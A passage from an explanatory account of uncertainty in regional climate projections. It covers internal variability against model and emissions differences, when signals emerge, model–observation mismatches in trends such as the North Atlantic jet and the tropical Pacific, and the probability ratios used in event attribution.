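| Temperature, CMIP6 | 2015–2024 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| | 2045–2054 | 9% | 65% | 26% |
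| | 2085–2094 | 1% | 45% | 54% |
| Temperature, CMIP5 | 2015–2024 | 55% | 14% | 31% |
| | 2045–2054 | 9% | 26% | 65% |
| | 2085–2094 | 2% | 24% | 74% |
| Rainfall, large ensembles | 2015–2024 | Up to 91% | 9% | Small |
| | 2045–2054 | Up to 66% | 34% | Small |

Internal variability in temperature stays about the same size all century. Its share of the total forecast uncertainty falls from over half to almost nothing because the uncertainty from differences between models and from future emissions grows.

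The two generations of models differ a good deal, for reasons that have little to do with the climate of any one place. CMIP6 includes the hot models, which widen the spread between models. The CMIP5 scenarios diverge after 2005 and the CMIP6 scenarios after 2014, so the CMIP5 scenarios have already moved apart by the first decade in the table. When Lehner and colleagues compared the generations at the same level of global warming, the uncertainty in global rainfall was almost identical in both.

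The emissions share also depends on which scenarios a researcher includes. Nobody assigns probabilities to the scenarios, so the method weights them equally. Suppose four scenarios lead to 1.8, 2.7, 3.6 and 4.4 °C of warming by 2090. The variance among them is 0.95, or 0.54 without the hottest scenario. Leaving that scenario out would lower the emissions share in the CMIP6 row from 54% to about 40%.

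Maher and colleagues compared 2050–2099 with 1950–1999 in six large ensembles under very high emissions. By the later period, differences between the models were larger than internal variability for local rainfall in most regions and for temperature almost everywhere. Over large areas, the models projected the same direction of change in rainfall but very different amounts.

The IPCC ranks model differences as the most important source of rainfall uncertainty in all its periods, even 2021–2040, which seems to contradict the table. This is partly because the IPCC used 20-year averages and Lehner and colleagues used 10-year averages. If yearly rainfall varies by 15% and the models' forced responses differ by 5%, internal variability supplies 47% of the variance in a 10-year average, 31% in a 20-year average and 15% in a 50-year average, counting only the noise in the future period. Chance therefore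 accounts for a larger share of the uncertainty for a reservoir operator worried about a dry decade than for an engineer designing for half a century, even when both use the same runs.

The choice of scenario has little effect on rainfall in any of these studies. *Consequences of Global Warming of 1.5 °C and 2 °C*, a study of the contiguous United States, recommends that assessments of local rainfall use many models rather than many scenarios from a few models. This advice is sound, but the study used only one run of each model, and the advice should also call for several runs of each.

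### Summer rain in southern Africa and winter rain in California

Rain in much of southern Africa peaks between December and February, and many farmers there have no irrigation. *Internally Driven Variability of the Angola Low* (Monerie, Dieppois and colleagues, 2024) examined that season in 880 runs from five large ensembles, each with 30 to 50 runs under each of four emissions scenarios. For 2020–2040, some runs projected a wetter region and others from the same model projected a drier one. Internal variability was the largest source of uncertainty until between the 2050s and 2080 (the paper gives both dates). After that, differences between models contributed about as much uncertainty. Emissions contributed only moderately throughout.

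Much of the spread came from the position of the Angola Low, an area of low pressure that forms over the region in summer. In runs where the low moves south, stronger winds bring more moisture from the Indian Ocean and rainfall increases. Where it moves north, rainfall decreases. This shift in circulation alone accounted for about 60% of the uncertainty in rainfall, and including the circulation over the Pacific raised the figure to 64%.

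Those percentages are probably too high for the ensembles as a whole. Monerie and colleagues calculated them from the three runs with the largest increase in rainfall and the three with the largest decrease, for each model, scenario and year, and leaving out the runs in between usually makes a relationship look stronger. The link would help forecasters only if they could predict the position of the low, which varies mostly by chance. The models also simulate too much rain in the region and too strong a circulation around the low, which may exaggerate the uncertainty.

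Results are similar on the west coast of North America. Lehner and colleagues found that internal variability accounts for more than 70% of the uncertainty in winter rainfall near Seattle, even at the end of the century. For California, *Uncertainty in El Niño-like warming and California precipitation changes* (Dong, Leung and colleagues, 2021) combined 190 runs from three large ensembles with 128 from CMIP5 and CMIP6. Internal variability accounted for more than 80% of the uncertainty in rainfall trends over about 40 years when measured as a ratio of standard deviations, or about 64% as a share of variance.

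Dong and colleagues attribute part of the spread in trends to a slow variation in Pacific Ocean temperatures called the Interdecadal Pacific Oscillation. When they subtracted its effect, the range of trends narrowed by 0.3% to 26%, depending on the model and the period. Even a perfect forecast of the oscillation would therefore leave most of the uncertainty.

### When a signal emerges from the noise

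The time of emergence is the date when a forced change becomes distinguishable from internal variability. *Early and widespread emergence of regional warming* (2025) finds that warming in average temperature had emerged over more than half of the world's land by 2000 and over more than 90% by 2020.

Changes in extremes take longer to emerge, especially changes in extreme rainfall. Schuhen, Iles and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of climate change signal in CMIP6 extreme indices*, studied 27 yearly measures, such as the hottest day and the wettest day, in 21 climate models. They compared the values for 1850–1900 with those in every later 20-year window. They counted a change as having emerged once a window differed significantly from the early period and at least 95% of the later windows did too.

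With 51 early values and 20 later ones, their test detects a shift of 0.9 standard deviations about 80% of the time. If the hottest day of the year varies by 1 °C from year to year, that is a rise of 0.9 °C. In the engineer's town, where the wettest day varies by 23%, that day has to become about 21% wetter for the same chance of detection. At 7% per degree, this takes nearly 3 °C of warming since the late nineteenth century.

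Their results agree with this calculation. The change in the hottest day of the year emerged between 1930 and 1990 in the tropics, where temperature varies little, and between 1990 and 2010 in the northern middle and high latitudes. The change in the wettest day did not emerge in any region before 2070 under low emissions. Under very high emissions, it emerged only in the far north, central Africa and the Tibetan Plateau, even though rainfall on the wettest day, averaged over global land, rose by more than 20% by 2100. In many other regions, the models disagreed about whether the change emerged. Changes in measures of rarer, heavier rain, which engineers most need to know about, emerged later than changes in measures of ordinary rain.

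Estimates differ widely on how much of the world has seen a detectable change in average rainfall. *Precipitation extremes and depth-duration-frequency under internal climate variability* cites an estimate that human-caused changes were already extractable over 36–41% of the globe in 2000–2009, and would be over 68–75% in 2050 and 86–88% in 2100. It also cites a study that found little or no change in yearly rainfall over about 76% of the world's land between 1940 and 2009. The studies probably define a detectable change differently, as a statistical analysis may extract a faint signal long before a farmer could notice it.

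Some of the disagreement comes from the polynomial method. Wang, Chen and Lin (2026) analysed 550 runs of eight models under very high emissions in *Disentangling Internal Variability and Forced Response in Global Land Monsoon Projection Uncertainty*. The fitted curve absorbed some of the natural swings, which made the signal look stronger and the noise weaker. As a result, the method dated the emergence of changes in monsoon rain about ten years too early. In most monsoon regions, internal variability was the main source of uncertainty in single grid cells until 2059. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *New Study Reveals Human Climate Fingerprint on Global Monsoons to Emerge* (2026) adds that differences between models become the main source after 2080.

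Averaging climate models can make it seem that a change in rainfall will take longer to stand out from natural variability than it really will. Lickley and Fletcher (2024), in *Bayesian Estimation of Advanced Warning Time of Precipitation Emergence*, report that models disagree on the direction of rainfall change over about half of the Earth. In those places, increases in some models cancel decreases in others, so the average change is too small. The real change could stand out fairly soon, but nobody knows yet whether it will be an increase or a decrease.

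Volcanic eruptions add variability that most projections leave out. According to *Potential Influences of Volcanic Eruptions on Future Global Land Monsoon Precipitation Changes*, including realistic eruptions increased the spread of monsoon rainfall between model runs by 17.5%. Over about 60% of the monsoon area, the climate change signal also emerged from natural variability five years later on average.

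### Chance in the model and chance in the world

A large ensemble measures a model's internal variability. If the real climate varies more or less than the model, the estimate will be wrong, and adding runs won't correct it. In the valley where the forced response is a 4% increase in rainfall, the model gives a 20% chance of a drier outcome. That chance would be about 29% if real rainfall varied one and a half times as much as the model's, and about 5% if it varied half as much.

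The models differ so much in the size of their internal variability that they can't all be right. Internal variability makes up 40% to 80% of the uncertainty in Sahel summer rainfall during the first half of the century, depending on which of the seven ensembles is used for the estimate. That range implies that swings from decade to decade are about 2.4 times as large in the most variable model as in the steadiest. Hawkins and Sutton found a similar problem with global temperature, whose yearly variability ranged from 0.06 to 0.20 °C among their models, compared with about 0.10 °C in observations.

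Observations can rule out the worst of these models but are a weak check on the rest. A century of rainfall data contains only ten decades, and a standard deviation calculated from ten values has an error of about 24%. A model that exaggerates the variation between decades by 30% would therefore usually pass. The evidence that some models get variability wrong comes from comparing many places or many forecasts at once.

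Exaggerated variability also makes a model harder to refute. Suppose the valley's rainfall drops by 8% when the model's forced response is a 4% rise. If the standard error from chance is 4.7 points in the model, the outcome is 2.6 standard errors from the forced response and counts against the model. If the model's rainfall varied one and a half times as much, the outcome would be only 1.7 standard errors away, and most researchers would accept it as consistent with the model.

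For a related reason, agreement among models is weak evidence. Many of the models share code. Even among the six that Maher and colleagues chose, two have the same ocean, sea ice and land components, and a third uses an older version of the same ocean model, though the three behaved differently enough for the team to treat them as independent. The IPCC calls a projected rainfall change robust if at least 66% of the models have a signal-to-noise ratio above 1 and at least 80% (36 out of 45) agree on its direction. This is a sensible filter, but if the errors of 45 models had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the 45 would be equivalent to only about three independent models, by the same formula as for neighbouring rain gauges.

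In 2009, Hawkins and Sutton measured how far climate models differ from one another, which they called "spread", and distinguished it from "skill", which concerns how far predictions differ from observations. They noted that the relationship between the two is rarely simple in weather forecasting, and that very little research had yet examined it for climate. They thought their own estimates were probably a lower limit on the true uncertainty.

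## Observed regional trends compared with simulated ones

Only a few published projections are old enough to check against observations, and most of those are global. Regional hindcasts, which are simulations of past climate, are far more common, because satellites and weather stations have recorded regional trends for decades and modellers have simulated the same decades hundreds of times. A hindcast that matches observations is weaker evidence than a correct projection would be. The difference is smaller for regional trends, because modellers mostly tune their models to global averages.

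### Where the observed trend falls among the runs

Researchers calculate the trend in a quantity, such as winter rainfall in southern Europe from 1980 to 2020, in the observations and in every model run. If the models have the right forced response and the right amount of internal variability, the real world is statistically one more run, so the observed trend is equally likely to have any rank among the simulated ones. With 99 runs, the observed trend would exceed all the simulated trends 1% of the time.

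Comparing the observations with the average of the model runs is a mistake, because averaging removes chance variation from the simulated trend while the observed trend still contains it. Simpson and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the observed trend with individual runs. The average does show the effect of forcing in the models without the chance variation of single runs, which is why *Two model-observation comparisons confirm* (2024), a post on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog, defends using it.

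The full spread of runs can also be misleading. Researchers usually pool runs from many models, and a few models often supply most of them. In one comparison by Simpson and colleagues, five of the 41 models supplied 203 of the 303 runs. The pooled spread also includes the differences between models, and the wider it is, the more easily an observed trend falls inside it. Runs can also match a regional trend while getting global warming wrong. CMIP5 models reproduced the observed shrinking of Arctic sea ice only in runs where the globe warmed more than it really did.

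### Twenty-seven trends

Simpson and colleagues reviewed published comparisons for 27 quantities and sorted them into four groups.

| Verdict | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 10 | Global temperature; total water vapour in the air; worldwide increase in extreme rain; warming of the Arctic |
| Partial success (usually the right direction but the wrong size) | 7 | Rainfall contrast between the wet and dry tropics; warming of the air high above the tropics; growth of the Earth's energy imbalance |
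| Discrepancy | 6 | Temperature contrast across the tropical Pacific; winter jet over the North Atlantic; summer heat in western and central Europe; humidity in dry regions |
| Uncertain | 4 | Winter cooling in central Eurasia; strengthening of Southern Hemisphere storms |

The successes all cover the globe, a hemisphere, the tropics or the Arctic, while most of the discrepancies concern one part of an ocean or continent. The successes include no trend in a single region's rainfall.

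Models and observations broadly agree that extreme rain has become more intense worldwide, but whether they agree on the size of the increase depends on the measure, and regional patterns are more uncertain. Detecting the expected trend in rainfall on the wettest day of the year takes about 125 years of records from the single gauge in the engineer's town, but about 27 years with 100 independent gauges. Existing records are therefore long enough to detect the trend worldwide but not in the town.

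Models also reproduce some regional trends in atmospheric circulation. The summer jet stream over Eurasia, a band of strong westerly winds high in the atmosphere, weakened between 1980 and 2023 by about as much as the models simulate. Researchers attribute much of the weakening to aerosols.

In dry regions, models can get even the better-understood thermodynamic part wrong. They simulate that moisture in the air near the ground rises by close to 7% per degree of warming, but observations show no rise on average. Drier air takes more water out of soil and plants, so drought projections for these regions may be too mild.

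### The temperature contrast across the tropical Pacific

The western tropical Pacific is warmer than the eastern, partly because trade winds push warm surface water west and cold water rises in the east to replace it. In most models, greenhouse gases reduce this contrast over the past few decades, but the observed contrast has grown. Simpson and colleagues compared the observed trend from 1979 to 2023 with 495 simulations, and only one had a trend as large as the central observed estimate. The sea temperature record is uncertain, but only 20 simulations, about 4%, exceeded even the lowest estimate of the observed trend. The mismatch also persists when researchers change the start and end years.

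Researchers have not agreed on why the simulated and observed trends differ. Models have errors in their average climate of the tropical Pacific, which could distort their response to forcing. Models also simulate warming in the Southern Ocean, which has cooled slightly since 1979, and cool water there can influence the tropics. Experiments give some support to both explanations. Large natural swings probably also contributed.

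The mismatch matters far outside the Pacific. Model runs in which the eastern tropical Pacific warms more also tend to show more global warming, so part of the models' excess warming probably comes from there. But the globe has warmed more than this relationship would predict from the small warming observed in the eastern Pacific. This is compatible with Gyuleva and colleagues' argument that the cool water has been holding global warming back. If the contrast shrinks again, global warming will speed up. If it persists, the models' projections of rainfall around the Pacific, including in California, will be based on the wrong ocean pattern.

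### The winter jet over the North Atlantic

The North Atlantic jet stream steers winter storms towards Europe. Blackport and Fyfe (2022), in *Climate models fail to capture strengthening wintertime North Atlantic jet*, measured its winter speed from 1951 to 2020 in a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with a weather model. The jet sped up by 0.52 metres per second per decade, or about 3.6 metres per second over the period. The average trend in the models was about 20 times weaker. None of the 303 runs from 44 CMIP6 models had a trend as large as the observed one.

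Only four runs reached half the observed trend. If the runs' trends follow a normal curve, the observed trend is about 4.7 standard deviations above their average. Most of the spread between runs seems to come from chance, since 50 runs of a single model vary almost as much as the whole set. Natural swings in the jet would have to be more than twice as large in reality as in the models to bring the observed trend within two standard deviations of the runs' average.

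The jet's history is a reason for some caution. It strengthened from 1965 to 1990 and then weakened until 2005, and scientists debated whether greenhouse gases had caused the strengthening and melting Arctic ice the weakening. The jet was stronger in 2010–2020 than in any other 11-year period since 1950. The reanalysis also starts when the jet was relatively weak, which makes the trend steeper. A sparser reanalysis that goes back to 1900 gives a trend at the extreme end of the models' range rather than beyond it.

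Blackport and Fyfe tested several explanations for the mismatch between the observed and simulated jet, including the warming of the Arctic and the tropics, ocean temperatures, a slow natural oscillation of the Atlantic and errors in the jet's average position, but none accounted for it. According to the models, the observed pattern of warming should have weakened the jet. The two main remaining possibilities are that greenhouse gases are strengthening the jet in a way the models don't simulate, or that the real jet has slow natural swings that are absent from the models.

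Northern Europe has become wetter in winter and southern Europe drier, and Blackport and Fyfe attribute 60–70% of these changes to the jet. If the jet's strengthening is a forced response, the drying will probably continue much faster than the models project. If it is natural variability, the drying could stop or reverse, but the models' ranges for future rainfall are too narrow. Rain gauges in northern Europe show smaller increases than the reanalysis, closer to the models, but in southern Europe one gauge dataset is even further outside the models' range than the reanalysis.

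### Hot days in Western Europe

Noest, Pinto and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of atmospheric circulation changes* that the hottest day of the summer in Western Europe has warmed by 3.3 °C (range 2.5 to 4.2) for each degree of global warming since 1950. To find out how much of this came from changing winds, they adjusted all past temperatures to the climate of 2023, then replaced each day's temperatures with those of another day with a similar wind pattern. Any remaining trend had to come from changes in how often each pattern occurs. The remaining trend was 1.0 °C per degree of global warming (range 0.5 to 1.5), and much of it comes from more frequent southerly winds that carry hot air into Western Europe.

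Noest and colleagues cite earlier work on 170 simulations, none of which had a circulation-driven trend in the hottest summer day as large as the observed one. Their own comparison, for spring, found better agreement between models and observations. Between 1950 and 2014, the hottest spring day warmed by 2.9 °C per degree of global warming. The average of 105 runs from two models was 1.7 °C, but ten runs reached the observed trend.

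The spring result shows that a model can simulate very fast regional warming by chance, even when its average is too low. However, all ten runs that warmed fast enough came from the Japanese model MIROC6, and none of the 55 runs of the British HadGEM3 did. Changing winds also added only about 0.3 °C per degree to the hottest spring day over that period, and they added more in four of the eight runs where the team could test this. The spring result therefore does little to explain the summer mismatch, where the winds contribute several times more.

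The table compares the four trends.

| Trend | Period | Runs with a trend as large as observed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature contrast across the tropical Pacific | 1979–2023 | 1 of 495 |
| Speed of the winter jet over the North Atlantic | 1951–2020 | 0 of 303 |
| Hottest summer day in Western Europe, part due to winds | 1950–2022 | 0 of 170 |
| Hottest spring day in Western Europe, total | 1950–2014 | 10 of 105 |

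Averaging over a large region can hide errors in simulated local trends. In *Increase in European summer heatwaves driven by greenhouse gases*, Huntingford, Ye and Osprey (2026) counted summer heatwave days in a reanalysis and in seven models. From 1980 to 2020, the European average rose by about 2.5 days per decade in both. But the models underestimated the increase in southern and eastern Europe, so they presumably overestimated it elsewhere. The frequency of high-pressure systems that block the usual westerly winds increased much more in the reanalysis than in the models, and in most of the models internal variability was too small to explain the difference.

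The cause of the summer mismatch makes a large difference to planners. Suppose the world warms by another 0.5 °C. If the whole observed trend is forced and continues, the hottest summer day in Western Europe will warm by about another 1.7 °C. If the winds' contribution to the trend was due to chance and stops, that day will warm by about 1.2 °C, or by about 0.7 °C if the winds reverse at the same rate.

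### Five causes of a mismatch

Simpson and colleagues list five possible reasons why an observed trend disagrees with simulated ones. The models' response to forcing may be wrong, their internal variability may be wrong, or the modellers may have given them the wrong forcing. The observations may also be wrong, or the researcher may have compared them with the simulations incorrectly.

One study found that the coldest night of the year became colder across the northern middle latitudes between 1990 and 2013, although models simulated warming. The apparent cooling arose because some stations in the warmer, southern part of the region had stopped reporting, which shifted the average towards the colder north. Suppose 100 southern stations have a coldest night of −10 °C and 100 northern stations have one of −30 °C, giving an average of −20 °C. If half of the southern stations close, the average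 falls to −23.3 °C, although no place has become colder. Once researchers accounted for the missing stations, the actual observations showed a weak warming, well inside the range of 300 model runs.

Errors in the observations have caused similar reversals. Early studies found that the tropics were expanding much faster than in models, but newer reanalyses and better measures of the tropics' edge removed nearly all of the difference. In four reanalyses, winter storms in the Southern Hemisphere strengthened much faster than in models. A later comparison with eight reanalyses found that the gap depends strongly on which one is used, so the size of the models' error is unknown.

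Models can also fail because the forcing that modellers give them is inaccurate or incomplete. CMIP5 models did not reproduce the weakening of summer storms in the Northern Hemisphere, but CMIP6 models do. One explanation is that the newer models use better estimates of past aerosol emissions, though researchers have demonstrated this effect in only one model so far. In the Midwestern United States, the hottest days have warmed less than most models simulate. Some of the gap may come from more intensive farming, which many simulations do not fully include, and some from chance.

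These three causes need not affect projections. A missing weather station, for example, does not make a model's rainfall projection for 2060 wrong. Errors in the simulated forced response or internal variability do carry over into projections, so researchers try to rule out the three other causes first. They have not finished doing so for any of the six discrepancies, though they have checked the tropical Pacific most thoroughly.

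A simulated trend that matches the observed one still needs checking, because two errors can cancel. Models simulate the poleward shift of the jet streams at about the observed rate. But they may have the wrong relationship between this shift and the warming of the air high above the tropics, which scientists think helps to cause it. If so, the simulated shift may not keep matching the observed one.

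### How many mismatches chance would produce

Researchers who compare many trends will find mismatches even if the models are perfect. Suppose they examine three quantities in 20 regions and four seasons, which makes 240 comparisons. If they count any observed trend outside the central 95% of runs as a mismatch, they should expect 12 mismatches by chance. Testing trends of several lengths would add more. Simpson and colleagues also suspect that discrepancies are easier to publish than successes, so the published record probably contains too many of them.

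An observed trend outside the range of all the runs is less remarkable than it sounds. With 303 runs and perfect models, this would happen in about 0.7% of comparisons, or once or twice in 240. The result for European heat is also less remarkable, because 170 runs cannot show that an event is much rarer than one in 170.

The size of the gap is better evidence. A trend 4.7 standard deviations from the models' average would occur by chance about once in a million comparisons, so making 240 comparisons cannot explain the mismatch in the North Atlantic jet. This calculation assumes that the models' variability is roughly right, which is one of the points in doubt. If it is wrong, though, the mismatch is due to a model error rather than luck in choosing what to compare.

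For the tropical Pacific, the better evidence is that models get several related trends wrong together. Observations show that the trade winds have strengthened and the eastern ocean has cooled. When modellers force a model to follow the observed sea temperatures, it simulates the trends in clouds and Southern Hemisphere storms more accurately. So the change in the ocean is probably real, and the models respond realistically to it. The errors in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean may also have a common source, so the six discrepancies may not be independent.

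Simpson and colleagues propose an annual report that compares observed and simulated trends. It would be most useful if the list of trends were fixed in advance, because the report would then have to include the trends that models simulated correctly as well as those they got wrong.

### Whether the standard approach has reached its limit

In *The other climate crisis*, published in *Nature* in March 2025, Tiffany Shaw of the University of Chicago and Bjorn Stevens of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology consider what these recurring discrepancies mean. Shaw also co-led the review by Simpson and colleagues, published the same month. According to the institute's summary of Shaw and Stevens's argument, *Regional climate signals pose new challenges for climate science*, climate scientists have assumed for 60 years that the large-scale state of the atmosphere determines the average effect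 of small processes such as clouds. This "standard approach" lets a model use an approximate formula in place of each cloud. It correctly predicted global warming and several of its broad features, such as the cooling of the upper atmosphere.

Shaw and Stevens think the assumption may be failing for regional change, particularly in the tropics, where small storms can grow into large circulation changes, a process that current models do not include. They compare the situation with physics around 1900, when anomalies accumulated until physicists replaced part of the theory. They leave open whether the same will happen in climate science, since many surprises may turn out to have ordinary explanations. Their summary states that the eastern tropical Pacific cooled "contrary to all model predictions", which is a slight overstatement because one run in 495 matched.

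Van Oldenborgh and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of regional climate model trends*, compared observed local trends across the globe with the range of the CMIP5 models. Observed rainfall trends fell outside the range too often, and so did temperature trends once the team removed the effect of global warming. Shaw (2026), in the lecture slides *Predicting climate change*, argues that researchers have quantified the uncertainty of regional predictions but "never calibrated" it with observations. That is true of Hawkins and Sutton's method, but van Oldenborgh and colleagues did make such a check. Shaw and Kang (March 2026), in *Understanding regional discrepancies using the climate model hierarchy*, reported that discrepancies were still accumulating. They want to trace each one with a series of simpler models, which leave out processes one at a time until the error appears or disappears.

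The number of known discrepancies can grow even if the models aren't getting worse. Many satellite records began around 1979, so they were 30 years long in 2009 and 45 years long in 2024. By the n^1.5 rule for trends, the standard error of a trend fell by almost half over those 15 years. A model error that researchers could not detect in 2009 can now be obvious, even if its size hasn't changed. But some of the projections that planners used in 2009 already contained these errors.

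Simpson and colleagues also now count as successes at least three trends for which earlier work found a mismatch between simulations and observations: extreme cold, the widening of the tropics and summer storms. The comparison with physics in 1900 therefore seems premature. Shaw and Stevens's narrower claim, that good global predictions do not guarantee good regional ones, is better supported.

Research funders increasingly require studies of health, farming and fisheries to include climate projections. The philosopher Eric Winsberg (2025) argues that this rewards researchers for using regional detail that climate science cannot reliably provide.

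### Models with kilometre-wide grid cells

One proposed solution is to make the grid cells much smaller. CMIP6 models typically have cells 50 to 100 km wide, and the usual way to add detail is to run a finer model over one region, using the global model's weather at its edges. If the global model puts the storm track in the wrong place, the error carries over to the regional model. *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations* (2026) argues for fine cells over the whole planet, which represent mountains and deep storm clouds directly and treat all regions consistently. They would also allow small storms to affect large-scale winds, the connection that Shaw and Stevens think is missing. In an exchange with the historian of science Naomi Oreskes in Scientific American, supporters of one-kilometre models argued that these would show much more clearly how climate change will unfold, and that people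 could die for lack of preparation if scientists declared the science finished.

The evidence so far is mixed. Simpson and colleagues describe a version of the American model CESM1 with grid cells of about 25 km in the atmosphere and 10 km in the ocean. Its trends in sea temperature, winds and rainfall are closer to the observed ones than the coarser version's, and in forecasts started from observed conditions it warms the eastern tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean less. The result is encouraging for the best-documented discrepancy, but it comes from one model, and nobody yet knows which of the improved processes made the difference.

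Blackport and Fyfe compared North Atlantic jet trends in fine- and coarse-resolution versions of several models and found almost no difference. They acknowledge that grid cells smaller than 25 km might be necessary.

Models with still finer cells also have errors. *Evaluating local climate in global storm-resolving models with the Köppen-Geiger classification* (2026) tested two of them, ICON and IFS-FESOM, against a standard map that divides the world into climate zones by temperature and rainfall. Both reproduced the global pattern but had substantial errors in tropical rainforests and dry regions. The difference between the two models was also larger than the change in climate over the 30 simulated years.

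The other obstacle is computing time. Halving the width of the cells takes about eight times as much computing, because there are four times as many cells and the model needs twice as many time steps. Going from 100 km cells to 1 km cells therefore takes roughly a million times as much. Modellers are working on this, as in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025), but all the comparisons in this section needed dozens or hundreds of runs to separate model error from chance. With only one or two kilometre-scale runs, a researcher could not tell whether a closer match with the observed jet came from a better model or from chance.

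In *The need for pluralism in climate modelling*, Baldissera Pacchetti, Jebeile and Thompson (2024) object to making finer grids the main priority. They dispute that more detailed output leads to better decisions, and models with kilometre-wide cells still need approximate formulas for some key processes. They would continue developing global models but spend part of the money on other methods, such as storylines, which trace the chain of causes behind a plausible event without giving it a probability. Their argument is strongest for decisions that have to work under almost any outcome, and weaker for an engineer who has to choose the diameter of a storm drain.

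Shaw also points to AI emulators, programs that learn to predict the weather from past data. One of them came closer than a physics-based model to the observed humidity trend in the south-western United States between 1981 and 2021. Researchers are still testing whether it did so for the right reason. If its training data included those decades, the result is at best a hindcast, and researchers would still need to test whether the emulator works in a climate warmer than any it was trained on.

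### The Energy Department's review

Critics of climate policy have used these mismatches to argue that climate models are unreliable in general. *Is climate science in crisis?*, from the campaign group Net Zero Watch, quotes Shaw and Stevens to suggest that it may be time to question the consensus. But Shaw and Stevens say the discrepancies do not weaken the case for cutting emissions, because the prediction of global warming rests on well-understood physics and has come true.

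In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a review of climate science by five researchers who had long criticised mainstream assessments. *CEI Comments on Department of Energy Climate Science Report* (Legates and Lewis, 2025), written for a think tank that opposes climate regulation, lists the review's contents, which include a chapter on discrepancies between models and measurements. That chapter has sections on surface warming, warming higher in the atmosphere, stratospheric cooling and snow cover.

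Some of these mismatches are real. Simpson and colleagues agree that most simulations warm the air high above the tropics too much, and a revision of one satellite dataset has widened the gap. They suggest several causes, including natural variability, errors in the forcing, remaining problems with the measurements and some models being too sensitive. So the mismatch is some evidence that the most sensitive models warm too much, but poor evidence that the others do. The models have simulated long-term surface warming well, and the CMIP3 and CMIP5 models warmed too slowly at the surface over the last 20 years.

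The climate scientist Andrew Dessler (2024) had already answered an earlier version of the argument, in which a critic used regional and seasonal mismatches to claim that models exaggerate global warming. He replied that the models have a very good record on global temperature, which is a separate question. After the Energy Department's review appeared, Dessler and Robert Kopp of Rutgers University organised a reply by more than 85 scientists, who accused the review of using data selectively and misrepresenting published research.

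The accusation of selective evidence matters here because models are wrong in both directions. They overestimate the warming of the upper tropical air and of the Midwest's hottest days. They underestimate the trend in Western Europe's summer heat and, since 2001, the growth of the Earth's energy imbalance. Citing only one kind of mismatch can therefore make the models look too hot or not hot enough. Even a single mismatch can support either conclusion. In the tropical Pacific, models may warm the eastern ocean too much, or a natural swing may be hiding warming that will arrive later.

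## Event attribution and the test it cannot have

Event attribution estimates how much human-caused warming changed the probability or strength of a particular weather event, such as a flood or heatwave. World Weather Attribution, an international group of scientists, often publishes such estimates within days of a disaster, and lawyers cite them in claims against oil companies. These estimates are harder to check than projections because nobody can observe what the weather would have been without global warming, whereas scientists can compare a projection for 2060 with the weather that year.

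### Two probabilities and a ratio

No weather event happens twice in exactly the same form, so the probability of one exact event is practically zero. Researchers therefore define a class of events, such as all three-day spells over France at least as hot as the latest one. They estimate the probability of that class in today's climate, p1, and in a climate without human-caused warming, p0. The probability ratio is

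PR = p1 / p0

A ratio of 2 means that warming made such events twice as likely. Some studies instead report the fraction of attributable risk, 1 − p0/p1. A ratio of 2 gives a fraction of 50%, and a ratio of 5 gives 80%.

One way to estimate the probabilities is to run two sets of climate model simulations, one with all the known forcings and one with only volcanoes and the sun. If 50 of 1,000 simulated summers cross the threshold in the first set and 10 of 1,000 in the second, the ratio of the probabilities is 5. Researchers can instead fit a curve for extremes, like the Gumbel curve in the engineer's town, to measurements and let it shift as global temperature rises. They then read off the probability at today's global temperature and at that of, say, 1900. This method needs no climate model, but it attributes to warming the effects of any other change that happened to run in parallel with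 global temperature.

Most rapid studies combine observations and climate models. *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) sets out a fixed sequence for doing this. Researchers first choose and define the event, then analyse the observations, discard models that perform badly, and merge the remaining results.

### A heatwave in France and a flood in Germany

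France had a record heatwave in late June 2019. World Weather Attribution analysed the average temperature over 26–28 June for the whole country and for Toulouse. Climate models showed that warming had made such heat at least five times more likely, while the temperature record suggested up to 100 times, according to The Independent's *Deadly European heatwave up to 100 times more likely*. The South China Morning Post reported that the three days were about 4 °C warmer than an equally rare June heatwave would have been in 1900. If such heat now comes once in 30 years, a fivefold increase means it would have come once in 150 years without warming, and a hundredfold increase means once in 3,000.

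In July 2021, heavy rain flooded parts of Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg. In *Attribution of the heavy rainfall events leading to severe flooding*, Tradowsky, Philip and colleagues (2023) estimated that, in today's climate, any given place in Western Europe can expect rain that heavy about once in 400 years. They also estimated that 1.2 °C of warming had increased the heaviest one-day summer rainfall by 3–19% and made such an event 1.2 to 9 times more likely.

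Ratios exaggerate differences at the high end, which makes the heat result seem the less certain one, since 100 is twenty times 5 while 9 is only 7.5 times 1.2. The logarithm of the ratio is a better measure of how much warming did relative to the weather's usual variation. For a rare event on a Gumbel curve, it is roughly the change that warming made in the event's size, divided by the curve's scale.

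| | French heat, 2019 | Western European rain, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio | 5 to 100 | 1.2 to 9 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 1.6 to 4.6 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| High end divided by low end | About 3 | About 12 |

By this measure the rainfall estimate is much wider than the heat estimate, and its low end is close to no effect. The comparison is rough because the heat figures are a lower bound from models and a high estimate from observations, not a formal interval.

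The rain result is less certain partly because warming changes rainfall little compared with its natural variation. Suppose a day with 96 mm of rain now comes once in 100 years in the engineer's town. If warming has made the heaviest days 3% wetter, such a day would have come once in about 133 years without it, so warming has made it about 1.3 times as likely. If warming has made them 19% wetter, the day would have come once in about 617 years and is now about 6.2 times as likely.

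Rainfall measurements are also worse than measurements of global temperature. *When rainfall 'misbehaves'* (Zachariah, Barnes et al., 2026) describes attribution studies of floods in eight countries in 2025. In these studies, rainfall datasets often differed in the size and even the direction of a trend, partly because gridded datasets smooth out local downpours. The models' results also varied widely.

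### Why nobody can check the ratio directly

Researchers could in principle check p1 by counting events, although a storm as rare as the one in 2021 would require thousands of station-years of data. They cannot check p0 this way, because no station has recorded a present-day climate without human-caused warming. Measurements from around 1900 are a partial substitute, but gauges were scarce then and the oceans were in a different phase of their slow natural variations.

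Another event soon afterwards would not show whether the ratio is right either. A storm with a 1-in-400 chance each year has a 2.5% chance of recurring in the same place within a decade. If it did, p1 would look too low. But the method may have underestimated p0 by the same factor, in which case the ratio would still be right.

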